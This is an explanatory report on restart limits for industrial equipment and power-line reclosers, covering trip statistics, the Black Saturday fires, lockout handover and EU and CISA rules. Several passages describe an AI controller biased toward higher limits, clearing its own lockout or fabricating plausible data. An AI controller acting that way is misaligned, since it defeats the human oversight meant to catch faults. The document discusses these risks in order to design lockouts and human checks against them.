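| Probability and cost | When the plant can also estimate how common faults are and what errors cost | Two to four restarts a week |

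If more than one limit applies, the strictest should be used. Heat determines how many restarts are allowed over a short period, while statistics or costs determine how many are allowed over a long one. If the trip is a safety function, the danger takes priority over these limits, which apply only after a person has approved a restart.

### Whether any fixed number is arbitrary

The choice of three restarts a week, rather than two or five, is partly arbitrary because it depends on guesses about costs and fault rates. The example costs could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and nothing changes physically in the pump between the third trip and the fourth.

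How much this matters depends on how much more often faulty equipment trips than healthy equipment. In the pump example, each trip multiplies the odds of a fault by 10, so even a tenfold error in the costs or in the share of faulty pumps changes the right limit by only one trip. If a recurring fault only doubled the trip rate, each trip would only double the odds, and the same error would move the limit by three or four trips, making it little more than a guess. Better evidence, such as readings from a pressure sensor on each side of the strainer, would then help more than a better limit.

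Unlimited restarts make sense only if a recurring fault never becomes worth a visit. That assumption is much less plausible than any of the estimates behind a limit of three.

A more constructive version of the objection is that the controller should calculate the probability after each trip instead of using a fixed count. Pizza and colleagues favour this, and point out that it takes little computing power and needs the same estimates as a well-chosen count. It would also take the timing of trips into account. But an operator on a night shift can check a count of three against the log more easily than they can check a probability of 49%. Pizza and colleagues mention that their method can also serve as a benchmark for simpler rules. A plant could use it that way when choosing the limit, and still give the controller a fixed count.

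### Revising the limit from plant records

The first limit will rest partly on estimates, so the plant should check it against operating experience. For each escalation, the plant needs to record what the technician found and whether the pump tripped again afterwards. It should also look for motors and pumps that broke down after several restarts but before reaching the limit.

An escalation may have been correct even if the technician reports "no fault found", because a loose wire, for example, may be making good contact during the test. If the pump then runs for two months without a trip, the escalation was probably false. If it trips again within days, the technician probably missed something, and raising the limit would be a mistake.

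Engineers can also test a proposed limit against old logs. This works less well for a higher limit than for a lower one, where the logs show exactly when the pump would have stopped. If the pump always stopped at its fourth trip, the logs can't show whether a fifth would have followed or how much damage it would have done. Raising a limit therefore calls for more caution than lowering it, and a plant might first try a higher limit on a pump with a working spare.

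More frequent trips alone don't justify raising the limit. At the refinery with the clogged strainer, a higher tolerance for trips would have hidden the effect of the maintenance cut. Grone notes that since 2016, the process safety standard IEC 61511 has required plants to monitor how often each safety function has to act and why.

Anyone on shift should be able to lower a limit, but only someone who understands the reason for it and does not gain directly from fewer stops should be able to raise it. A production manager sees the cost of a false escalation the same day, while the cost of a worn motor may appear in the maintenance budget a year later. An AI controller trained or judged on uptime has a similar bias toward higher limits.

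An electrical engineer with the motor's data should choose a limit based on heat. Manufacturers sometimes relax their starting limits while a plant is commissioning a motor, but Bryan advises asking them first. The maintenance engineer who reviews the escalations could choose a limit based on statistics or costs.

A limit that affects a safety function needs a formal review. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) lists demand rates among the design assumptions that a plant may have to check in operation. Hauge and Lundteigen recommend analysing the underlying causes if performance differs from the assumptions. They also recommend assessing the effects of a requested modification before making it, which may require going back to the original hazard analysis. The guidelines cover the safety system itself, but the same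 review makes sense for a restart limit in the basic control system, since raising it can add demands on the safety system.

Sometimes a plant needs to allow more restarts for a short time, for example while the power company repairs a faulty line. The controller should enforce an expiry time on any temporary increase, because otherwise the higher limit could still be in force years after the repair. The log should show who approved the increase and why.

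## What long-established restart limits have achieved

A plant that starts logging its restarts today may need years to learn whether its limit is right. Electric utilities already have such records for overhead power lines, which they have been restarting automatically since at least the 1920s. Some have tightened their limits because of disastrous fires and published the results.

### How a recloser works

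An automatic recloser is a switch on a power line that cuts the power when it detects a fault, waits, and turns the power back on. If a branch blew against the wire and has since fallen clear, the line stays on. If the fault is still there, the recloser cuts the power again. After a set number of tries it locks out, and the line stays off until a person restores it.

The Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce, in its *Final Report* (2011), described the usual sequence on lines in the Australian state of Victoria:

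1. The recloser cuts the power about half a second after the fault begins.
2. Five seconds later it restores the power. If the fault persists, it trips again after half a second.
3. After another five seconds it restores the power again, but this time it takes about two seconds to trip.
4. It repeats step 3 once. If the fault is still there, it locks out, and a crew usually patrols the line to find the cause.

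This sequence has four trips but only three restarts. The last two trips are deliberately slow so that a fuse or switch closer to the fault has time to operate and fewer customers lose power.

Like some motor drives, reclosers count consecutive attempts, so they can also miss a fault that returns every few hours. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* calls the proving time "reclaim time". If a line trips again straight after a person switches it on, a modern control does not reclose it automatically, because the fault is probably permanent.

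### What each attempt gains

In an ordinary year, 70% to 75% of faults on a distribution network are transient, according to *Electricity-caused fire*, a chapter of the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's 2010 final report. On a line with only a fuse, each of these faults cuts power for one to three hours while a crew replaces the fuse and patrols the line. A recloser can restore power within seconds.

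Energisa Minas Gerais, a Brazilian utility, found a similar share, with 76% of its faults in 2012 being temporary. S&C Electric's *Single-Phase Reclosers on Rural Distribution Lines Help Utility Improve Reliability* reports that after the utility replaced fuses with reclosers at ten sites, crew call-outs fell from 111 to 9 in the following year. S&C makes the reclosers. The drop is larger than the reclosers alone should have produced, because if 24% of the faults were lasting, about 27 call-outs should have remained. The sites may have had unusually many temporary faults, or the second year may have had milder weather.

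*Quantifying the Impact of Automated Reclosers on Supply Continuity* (Yasir, Wylie and colleagues, 2026) compared rural lines in Ireland before and after ESB Networks installed reclosers. Customers had far fewer interruptions and lost far fewer hours of supply afterwards. The number of faults in the case studies was similar in both periods, so weather is a less likely explanation for these results.

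Most of this benefit comes from the first attempt. In *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which as many as 90% of faults cleared within three attempts, but warn that the newest of these studies is decades old and the findings may no longer hold. One year of fault reports from 59 Finnish utilities, used by ABB, shows that a second or third attempt adds much less than the one before it. All attempts were less effective on networks with more underground cable, where branches and lightning cause fewer faults.

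The 90% figure is a total for three attempts. To see what a split could mean, suppose that the first attempt clears 75 faults in 100, the second 10 and the third 5:

| Attempt | Faults present before it | Faults cleared | Failed attempts | Failed attempts per fault cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0.33 |
| Second | 25 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Third | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Each failed attempt sends another burst of fault current through the line. On these assumed figures, the third attempt causes six times as many bursts per outage prevented as the first. A third attempt may still be worthwhile in a wet forest, where a burst does little harm and a crew might take hours to arrive.

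Utilities typically allow only one automatic attempt after a short circuit, for two reasons. Faults with higher currents are more likely to be permanent, according to ABB, and a short circuit disturbs the voltage for every customer of the substation.

These success rates may be slightly too high, because a restart that leaves the power on in a line with a dangerous fault would look like a success in a log of restarts. EPRI's *Distribution Protection Options to Reduce Damage and Improve Public Safety* (2020), from a research institute for the power industry, gives the example of a wire that breaks and falls to the ground. A fuse would leave the wire dead, but a recloser can turn the power back on and keep it on, because dry ground may carry too little current to trip it again. Some utilities found more live wires on the ground after they replaced fuses with reclosers.

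### Reclosing on Black Saturday

On Black Saturday, 7 February 2009, Victoria had the worst bushfires in its history. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission concluded that failed electrical equipment started five of the 11 major fires that began that day. The deadliest, at Kilmore East, killed 119 people. A wire had broken on a line that served 20 customers, and the recloser restarted the line three times.

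The broken wire arced four times, for 3.6 seconds in total. If the utility had turned off reclosing, the wire would have arced once, for 0.2 seconds. Experts told the Commission that the fire probably would not have started then.

SP AusNet, which owned the line, generally set such reclosers for two fast trips followed by two slower ones. If this recloser had that setting and each fast trip took 0.2 seconds, the slow trips took 1.6 seconds each. The same fault would then have produced these arcing times under other limits:

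| Setting | Restarts | Total arcing time |
|---|---|---|
| One fast trip | 0 | 0.2 seconds |
| Two fast trips | 1 | 0.4 seconds |
| One fast trip, one slow trip | 1 | 1.8 seconds |
| Two fast trips, two slow trips | 3 | 3.6 seconds |

The two settings that allow one restart differ by a factor of more than four, so limiting the number of restarts leaves much of the danger in place if each restart lasts too long.

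At Beechworth, reclosing tripled how long fault current flowed, and SP AusNet accepted that this made a fire more likely. But the lines that started the Coleraine and Horsham fires had no reclosers, so a restart limit could not have prevented either fire.

Black Saturday was also a day when restarts were unusually likely to fail. Only 85 of the 264 outages (32%) on SP AusNet's main rural network came from transient faults, compared with more than 70% over the long term. Five years of data from Powercor, the other large rural utility, show a smaller drop in this share on total fire ban days, when the authorities forbid open fires because of the weather.

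| Powercor's 22,000-volt lines | Ordinary day | Total fire ban day |
|---|---|---|
| Average breaker operations | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| Followed by a successful restart | 2.98 (70%) | 2.17 (53%) |
| Not followed by one | 1.26 | 1.89 |

Failures were 50% more frequent on fire ban days, although the breakers operated slightly less often. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the five years included 40 fire ban days, those days would have produced about 160 operations, giving the 53% a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Faults on the same day can share a cause, which widens that margin, but records from an inquiry into fires in 1977 showed the same pattern.

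A restart on a fire ban day is therefore less likely to work and more dangerous if it fails. The Commission recommended that utilities should allow only one restart on 22,000-volt lines on total fire ban days. It also recommended that they should turn off reclosing for the six most dangerous weeks of each fire season on single-wire lines, which supply remote areas and return the current through the ground.

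The rule was stricter for single-wire lines partly because of their equipment. Utilities could adjust most reclosers on the larger lines remotely, but the single-wire lines had more than 1,000 mechanical reclosers that a line worker had to adjust by hand. The Commission also expected little harm from turning them off. A third of Powercor's single-wire lines already had only fuses, and their reliability seemed acceptable.

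### How Victoria adapted the limit to the day

The state government set up the Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce to work out how to apply these recommendations. The taskforce commissioned tests of how electrical arcs ignite dry vegetation. In the worst conditions, a fault that lasted two seconds was almost certain to start a fire. To keep the probability low, a recloser had to cut the power within one or two tenths of a second.

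That result was evidence against the Commission's compromise for 22,000-volt lines, which allowed a slow trip after the single restart. The Taskforce preferred two fast trips in the most dangerous areas, even though they would sometimes cut off more customers than necessary.

The tests are also relevant to the formula for the chance of harm in repeated restarts, which assumes that each restart is independent of the last. After a five-second delay, a restart into the same fault was more likely to cause ignition than the original fault was. After about 30 seconds, it was no more likely, so the restarts were independent but still not safe. A longer wait also increases the risk of electrocution, for example after a car has hit a pole beside a busy road.

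The Taskforce recommended different settings for different areas and days. Code Red is the highest level of fire danger.

| Area | Total fire ban day | Code Red day |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% or so of rural lines | Two fast trips (one restart) | One fast trip (no restart) |
| Remaining rural lines | One fast and one slow trip (one restart) | One fast and one slow trip (one restart) |

The worst fifth of the lines accounted for about 80% of the losses that fires could cause, so it made sense to reserve the strictest settings for those lines. All the lines could keep the ordinary limit of three restarts for most of the year.

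Utilities in neighbouring New South Wales had instead concluded, in a guideline revised in 2010, that turning off reclosers generally created more risk than it removed. Rural areas there relied more on electric pumps for water, and people worried about communication sites without backup power. High-voltage lines also started a smaller share of fires than in Victoria. Both states could be right, because New South Wales faced more danger from outages and less from failed restarts than Victoria did.

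The Taskforce tried to measure the effect on customers during the summer of 2010–11. For six weeks, it allowed no automatic restarts on single-wire lines serving about 400 customers. It also planned to use different settings on fire ban days for three more groups of about 400 customers each, on 22,000-volt lines. The summer was mild, and customers said their supply was more reliable than the year before. The trial had too few faults to show how the tighter limits would affect customers in a bad summer.

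Changing the single-wire lines took years. Powercor's undated statement *Network safety improvements since Black Saturday* lists the recommendation on their reclosers as one of two still in progress. The Victorian Government's *Powerline Bushfire Safety Program*, which covers 2012 to 2019, reports more than 1,700 new reclosers on 30,000 kilometres of these lines. It also forecasts up to 70% fewer powerline fires in some cases, but from a different device that limits the current when a wire touches the ground, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of restart limits.

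### Fire-season settings in California

When its daily forecast shows an elevated fire risk, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) turns on settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a possible fault. Wischkaemper and colleagues explain that such settings also block automatic restarts.

*Installation of Powerline Safety Settings Essentially Complete in High Fire Risk Areas* (PG&E, 2022) gives results from a 2021 pilot of the settings on 11,500 miles of line. Fires on those lines that PG&E had to report to the state were 80% below the average of the previous three years. The settings now protect 44,000 miles of line and about two million customers, according to PG&E.

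PG&E's *EPSS fact sheet* (2025) reports a 65% reduction in 2024 from the average for 2018 to 2020, before the programme began. The comparison covers only conditions in which a fire was especially likely to be destructive, so a mild year should distort it less. However, some of the reduction probably came from other work the company did during the same years, when it also cut back trees, strengthened poles and put hundreds of miles of line underground.

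Even a perfect comparison would not isolate the effect of the restart limit, because the settings both shorten the first burst of current and prevent later ones. The Victorian tests suggest that both effects matter. The Californian figures support the combination of a fast trip, no restart and a patrol before the power returns.

PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* reports 57 reportable ignitions in high-threat districts during 2025, the fewest on record. That total reflects all of the company's fire prevention work.

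### The cost in outages

Wischkaemper and colleagues at Texas A&M University recorded the effects of a slowly failing cable fitting on a line with such settings. Over six and a half months, the fitting produced 79 short pulses of current, each of which ended by itself, often in less than a hundredth of a second. Nobody lost power under the ordinary settings, but three of the pulses came while the fire-season settings were on, and each time the recloser cut off 1,900 customers.

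In the trip shown in detail, the pulse had ended before the recloser opened. A crew then had to patrol a line with nothing to find, which lengthened the outage. The fitting was failing intermittently, so stopping after the first trip was a correct response to a real defect, but it did not show where the defect was. The sensitive recorders at the substation made it possible to link all 79 pulses, whereas the recloser registered three unexplained trips.

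PG&E acknowledged in 2022 that its settings cause outages and said it was working to reduce them. In 2025 it gave more than 3,700 batteries to customers at risk of losing power because of these settings or planned shutoffs. In November 2024, California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety accepted the company's plan but told it to make progress on evaluating how the settings affect those customers' safety (*Energy Safety Approves 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Update*).

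The Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce faced the same gap in the evidence. It estimated that the tightest limit could apply to as many as one in eight rural customers on a Code Red day, although far fewer would lose power. A patrol typically takes three skilled workers and a vehicle, so several line trips on one afternoon could occupy every crew. Losing power can also be dangerous in extreme heat. Victoria had an estimated 374 excess deaths during a heatwave in the last week of January 2009, but nobody knows whether outages contributed to any of them.

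Making each restart less harmful would ease this conflict. EPRI describes a recloser that tests the line with a very short pulse before restoring full power. In its example, an ordinary recloser with two restarts lets fault current flow for 90 cycles of alternating current, or 1.5 seconds on a North American line. The pulse version reduces this to about 30 cycles, nearly all of them before the first trip. A cheaper method is to set an ordinary recloser to trip quickly after each restart, which reduces the total to 36 to 40 cycles and still gives the line two chances to recover.

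### Numbers chosen by judgement

Few of the limits on power lines come directly from measurements like these. Wischkaemper and colleagues attribute the popularity of four trips before lockout to the hydraulic reclosers common in the mid-20th century. Later reclosers can use almost any sequence, but four trips remains common.

Powercor's fire-season policy relied on a table from the former state electricity company that related fault energy to the probability of a fire. Powercor looked up each line's maximum fault energy in the table to decide whether to turn off reclosing. It left reclosers on for single-wire lines because their fault energy was low. When the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission looked into the policy, Powercor could not find the analysis behind the table. By then, the Kilmore East fire, on SP AusNet's network, had shown that a fault on a single-wire line could release enough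 energy to start a fire.

The Taskforce's tests had compared delays of 5 and 30 seconds, but it recommended 24 seconds because the longest restart sequence already in use in the state took that long. It acknowledged that its choice of limits relied on judgement until better evidence was available on what outages cost on dangerous days.

Utilities also differ in what they do when the automatic attempts run out. In *Reclosure Jurisdictional Review Best Practice* (2022), from the Electrical Safety Authority in Ontario, Canada, three respondents said they tried the line once more about a minute later, one said it did not, and seven said it depended on circumstances. These replies do not show which practice leads to fewer accidents.

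### Reclosers that did not stop

A limit can also fail mechanically. The Texas A&M team has monitored distribution lines in five countries for a combined 2,500 circuit-years (one circuit-year is one line monitored for a year). It recorded several reclosers that should have locked out after three or four trips but tripped more times than that, for example six. In a dozen extreme cases at six utilities, reclosers restarted the line dozens or hundreds of times within minutes.

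One hydraulic recloser tripped and restarted about 320 times in 22 minutes. Six months earlier, it had done so 740 times. Another operated 1,100 times and then, three months later, 73 times. Wischkaemper and colleagues believe that the lockout mechanism in these reclosers had failed, though they have not established exactly how. In a few minutes, such a recloser can interrupt more faults than many others do in decades. This wears out its contacts and contaminates its oil, and each restart could also start a fire.

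Twelve cases in 2,500 circuit-years is about one per 200 circuit-years, so a utility with 1,000 similar lines could expect around five a year, although the monitored lines may not be typical. In most of the cases, the utility did not know anything unusual had happened. The hydraulic reclosers generally had no communication link, and someone had to visit them to read the total on their mechanical counters. The two repeat cases suggest that a recloser can return to service with the same lockout defect. A plant therefore needs to test that its own limit stops the equipment, and to count restarts with a separate device from the one that performs them.

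## Lockout and the handover to a person

Suppose the feed pump with the clogged strainer has a limit of three restarts in 24 hours. It restarts at 02:02, 02:04 and 02:06, and its fourth trip, at 02:40, puts it in lockout. The controller then takes these steps:

1. It leaves the motor's contactor open and refuses every start command, including any from the AI controller.
2. It closes the outlet valve so that liquid can't flow backwards through the pump.
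3. It reduces the heat to the distillation column, which could otherwise boil down without fresh feed.
4. It saves the recovery record, including the readings from before each reset.
5. It raises an alarm and sends the record to the operator.

Two of these steps concern equipment other than the pump, because a stopped pump is safe only if the rest of the plant can do without it.

### Equipment that must keep running

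The column can manage without feed for a while by recirculating its own liquid. A pump that cools a reactor is different. Suppose the reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid with a heat capacity of 2.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, and the reaction releases 500 kilowatts. Without cooling, the temperature rises by

500 / (10,000 × 2.5) = 0.02°C per second

or 1.2°C a minute. If the reactor normally runs at 90°C and the safety instrumented system acts at 120°C, the operator seems to have 25 minutes. But reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this one doubles its rate with every 10°C, the temperature reaches 120°C in about ten and a half minutes.

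A technician who is two hours away can't help in time, so a lockout of the cooling pump could cause the accident the limit is meant to prevent. The safe state here is a reactor that produces no more heat than the remaining cooling can remove. The controller should call a person at the first restart and start any spare pump. At the limit, it should shut down the reaction, for example by closing the valve that feeds in the reactants, and keep trying to restart the cooling pump. The repeated restarts may burn out the motor, but a runaway reaction would be much worse, so this case is an exception to the practice of applying the strictest limit.

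A plant can also lock out the AI controller and leave the equipment running. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises plants to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and to plan how they would bypass or replace the AI. After the cooling pump's third restart, the plant could revoke the AI controller's permission to send commands and have the basic control system hold the flow at a fixed setpoint. This helps if the AI controller was part of the problem, but it would not fix a mechanical fault such as a clogged strainer.

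### What the operator needs to know

An alarm that reads "Pump A locked out" leaves the operator to piece the night together from a log. A useful escalation for the feed pump would contain the following:

| Item | Example at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| Present state | Pump A off, outlet valve closed, column heat reduced |
| Count | Three restarts in 24 hours, which is the limit |
| Times | Trips at 02:00, 02:02, 02:04 and 02:40 |
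| First cause | Inlet pressure below 0.6 bar each time |
| What the controller tried | Three restarts of pump A, no switch to pump B |
| What changed between attempts | The AI controller cut the flow setpoint by 10% before the 02:06 restart |
| Remaining redundancy | Pump B is ready but shares pump A's inlet strainer |
| Time left to decide | Until 03:00, when the column must begin a 20-minute shutdown |

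The changed setpoint is easy to leave out. An operator who didn't know about it might see the third restart as progress, because the pump ran for 34 minutes instead of 20 seconds, and might reasonably try a fourth. With the strainer figures used earlier, a 10% cut in flow raises the inlet pressure from 0.5 to about 0.8 bar, which is above the trip setting. The lower flow therefore explains the longer run, and the strainer must have clogged further by 02:40.

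The entry on redundancy should show whether the suspected cause also affects the spare, since an operator who sees only "pump B ready" may start it. The deadline should be a clock time, because someone who reads "20 minutes left" ten minutes late will think they have ten minutes more than they do.

An AI controller can add a diagnosis to the handover message, but the counts and readings should come straight from the plant's recorder. CISA warns that AI can fabricate plausible but false data. The message should label any diagnosis as a diagnosis and name a measurement that could disprove it, such as the pressure difference across the strainer.

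More detail can make the message worse. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the information for controlling a machine to be unambiguous and easy to understand, without overloading the operator. The eight items above fit on one screen, and the operator can open the full pressure and flow records if needed.

### If nobody answers

An escalation may go unanswered because the operator is busy with another fault or the message goes to a phone with no signal. In an earlier example, 100 pumps with a limit of three restarts a week produced about 1.5 escalations a week, or 78 a year. If operators fail to take the correct action one time in ten, which is HSE's typical figure, they will fail to do so in about eight of those escalations each year. A plant therefore needs to plan for unanswered alarms as routine events.

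For the feed pump, the plan could be:

- **02:40:** The alarm goes to the control room operator.
- **02:45:** If nobody has taken on the fault, the system calls the shift supervisor and the technician on duty.
- **03:00:** If there is still no decision, the controller begins the column's shutdown.

Calling a second person would reduce the eight failures to about one a year if the two people's failures were independent. They may not be, because both people could depend on the same phone network or be dealing with the same emergency.

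The system should keep calling until a named person accepts the fault or chooses an action, and silencing the alarm shouldn't count as either. The controller should never resume automatic restarts just because a time limit has passed, since the lockout would then be only a longer delay between attempts.

A lost connection can also delay a remote command until it is dangerous to carry out. For example, the operator could send a remote reset and start at 02:50 while the network is down, and the commands could arrive at 03:30, when a technician has the strainer open. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection is lost or restored. Remote commands should therefore expire within seconds. The regulation also requires machines that run unsupervised to give a sound or light warning if a fault could endanger people, but a siren meets this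 requirement even if nobody is in the building to hear it.

### Who may reset, and after what check

Safety rules generally keep the reset separate from the start. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, a manual reset is likewise a deliberate action that clears the stop, after which the machine waits for a separate start command. In process plants, IEC 61511 requires the safety instrumented system to hold the safe state after a trip until a reset, unless the plant's own safety requirements specify otherwise. That exception allows automatic resets, but the plant has to justify them in advance, much as HSE advises.

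Between the lockout and the reset, someone may have their hands in the machine. ISO 14118 covers how to prevent unexpected start-up during such work. The Machinery Regulation requires a safe way to release stored energy and switches that disconnect the machine from its energy sources. These switches must be lockable if reconnection could endanger anyone. For the strainer, the technician would lock off the motor's supply, close the valves on both sides and release the pressure before opening the cover.

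The person who starts the pump again also needs to know that everyone is clear. The regulation offers three ways to ensure this:

- The operator can check from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone.
- The control system prevents a start while someone is there.
- If neither is possible, the machine gives a warning, and people have time to leave or to prevent the start.

An operator in a distant control room usually can't make the visual check. Some burner rules are stricter for this reason. Manitoba, for example, bans resetting a burner from out of sight after a flame failure. The Machinery Regulation also requires that using one control position blocks the others, except for their stop controls. Once a technician takes control at the pump, neither the control room nor an AI controller connected to it should be able to start the motor.

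The right check depends on why the pump locked out. A plant could divide the authority like this:

| Reason for the lockout | Who may reset | Check before the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Power dips that also affected neighbouring machines | Control room operator | The supply is steady and the motor has cooled |
| Low inlet pressure | Operator or technician at the pump | Strainer, inlet valve and pressure sensor |
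| Motor overload or short circuit | Electrician | Insulation, cables, and whether the shaft turns freely |
| Trip of a safety function | Shift supervisor, with the person who inspected | The danger has gone and the protection works |
| Second lockout from the same cause within a week | Maintenance engineer | Why the first repair failed |

The AI controller does not belong in this table. CISA writes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. Restarting an ordinary feed pump may not be a safety decision, so that advice doesn't settle every case. But if an AI controller can clear its own lockout, the lockout does not limit it. CISA also wants logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machine accounts, which would keep its resets from being mistaken for human decisions.

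### Current law and official guidance

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum number of restarts. The table separates the provisions that deal with restarting from the general ones.

| Provision | Date | Bearing on restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation: starting | 20 January 2027 | Direct. A restart needs a deliberate human action, or must be harmless if automatic |
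| Machinery Regulation: emergency stops, loss of power or network | 20 January 2027 | Direct. Neither a released stop nor a restored connection may start the machine unexpectedly |
| Machinery Regulation: self-evolving controls | 20 January 2027 | Indirect. It restricts what a learning system may do and change |
| AI Act: human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | General. People must be able to override and stop the system |
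| CISA guidance | Published December 2025, voluntary | General. It covers human involvement, fallback and logs |

The rule on starting applies after any stoppage, "whatever the cause", but a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. EU law therefore permits automatic recovery as long as every restart meets that condition. A pump's first restart may be harmless while a fourth within ten minutes overheats the motor, so a recovery limit is an obvious way for a manufacturer to meet the condition. The rule covers how manufacturers design machines, not when a plant should send a technician.

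The Machinery Regulation forbids self-evolving controls, such as AI controllers that keep learning, from acting outside their defined task. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings if this could create a hazard. An AI controller therefore could not lawfully raise its own restart limit through learning if that limit protected people. Safety software must also allow its decision data to be recorded and kept for a year, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to an authority. This duty may not cover a log of ordinary pump restarts.

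The AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can understand such a system's limitations, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no conditions for restarting the system or its equipment.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. It also removed machinery from the products the duties cover directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, points out that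 the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo". This is partly fair, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving controls will apply from January 2027, but requirements modelled on the AI Act's human oversight rules may follow about a year and a half later.

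Utilities come under a different part of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A waterworks and a chemical plant could therefore use the same AI controller on the same type of pump under different rules. The high-risk category may be small, though. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls it "a narrow gateway" and says a system must meet several conditions at once. An AI controller that restarts pumps only to maintain output might not count as high-risk. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly.

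CISA's guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests safety thresholds as points where a person steps in. The guidance has no rule on resets, but a recovery limit is one such threshold.

### Alarm overload and reflex resets

Lockout relies on the person who receives the escalation to think about it. An operator facing dozens of alarms may press reset without inspecting the equipment, and the lockout then adds only a delay and a signature. At the Salem nuclear plant and with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, people restarted equipment without finding the fault.

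Alarm overload is a problem in plants. HSE found that operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion there, or one every 2.4 seconds, which was too fast for anyone to investigate each one.

However, recovery limits should reduce the number of alarms. Suppose each trip of the feed pump raises three alarms, for low inlet pressure, low flow and low outlet pressure. If a fault trips the pump every six hours and the controller always restarts it, the operator receives 360 alarms in 30 days. If the controller instead locks the pump out on the fourth trip and the repair succeeds, the operator receives 12 alarms and one escalation.

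Alarm guidelines commonly treat one alarm every ten minutes, or about 1,000 a week, as a manageable average. The 1.5 weekly escalations from 100 pumps add very little to that, but an operator could easily overlook them among the rest, so they need their own place on the screen and a different sound. If a storm locks out 30 pumps at once, the system should produce one escalation that lists them all.

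*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 47 participants handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that recommended actions and some without. The AI system improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on how well participants understood the plant's state is less clear. According to the abstract, their understanding improved in the scenarios tested, but the introduction includes a warning about possible over-reliance and reduced awareness.

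The experiment did not study people resetting the same fault week after week, so it can't show whether the benefit would last. Abbas and colleagues also propose that a later version could take over control and ask the operator to approve an automated recovery, but operators may come to approve recoveries by reflex, just as they may with resets.

A plant can use its own log to estimate how often people reset a lockout without inspecting the equipment. If a pump is a six-minute walk from the control room and someone clears its lockout after two minutes, probably nobody went to look, unless a technician was already nearby. The share of resets that come too soon for an inspection is easy to track, and a rising share may mean that too many escalations are false.

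As evidence of an inspection, the reset form could require something the control room can't see, such as the reading on a gauge beside the strainer. A tick box marked "inspected" is much weaker, because people can tick it as automatically as they press reset. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses, and the same training would help here.

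A second approver helps less than it might seem. Suppose each person wrongly approves a reset one time in ten. If they judge independently, both are wrong one time in 100. But if the second person simply follows the first in 80% of cases, the chance that both are wrong is

0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082

or about one in 12, which is hardly better than one person alone. The second approver should therefore look at different evidence, for instance the pump's history while the first person inspects the pump. The AI Act does have a rule that two people must verify a result, but only for certain biometric identification systems. Requiring two people for every reset would also slow the plant down, so it makes more sense for safety functions and repeated lockouts.

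Counting manual resets can bring a recurring fault to an engineer's attention even if everyone resets by reflex. If the fault trips the pump every six hours, the limit is three automatic restarts in 24 hours, and each manual reset clears the count, the pump locks out and an operator restarts it about once a day, all year. A rule that refers the second lockout in a week to the maintenance engineer would alert them on the second day.

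### A one-touch reset on a production line

Lockouts cause real losses, so plants are under pressure to reset equipment quickly. *Reducing Actuator Fault Recovery Time in Automated Production Lines*, by Buddar, Sunanda and Hemalatha, describes a factory whose electric actuators, which move and clamp parts, locked out after drawing too much current. The drives ignored reset commands sent by software, so a technician had to open the electrical cabinet and switch the drive's control power off and on. Recovery took 15 to 20 minutes on average, most of it spent waiting for the technician.

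Buddar and colleagues added a relay that cuts the control power when an operator presses a button on a screen. The line's controller first checks five conditions:

- the actuator is stationary
- the emergency stop circuit is healthy
- the safety zones are clear
- the main machine is on hold
- adjacent axes have no faults

The controller then cuts the power, restores it and waits for the drive's ready signal. If the drive doesn't respond in time, the controller raises an alarm. Recovery now takes about three minutes, nobody has to open the cabinet, and the factory recorded no unsafe reset attempts.

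These checks make the reset safe for people nearby, but none of them identifies the cause of the trip. An emergency stop mid-movement can trip a healthy drive, in which case a quick reset is the right response. Misaligned fixtures and foreign objects in the actuator's path can also trip it, and a reset doesn't remove them. Buddar and colleagues don't describe counting repeated resets or requiring an inspection. The alarm sounds only if the drive fails to recover, so a drive that trips and recovers 20 times a day would never set it off. Cutting the power also clears the fault from the drive's memory, so the line's controller needs to save the fault code first.

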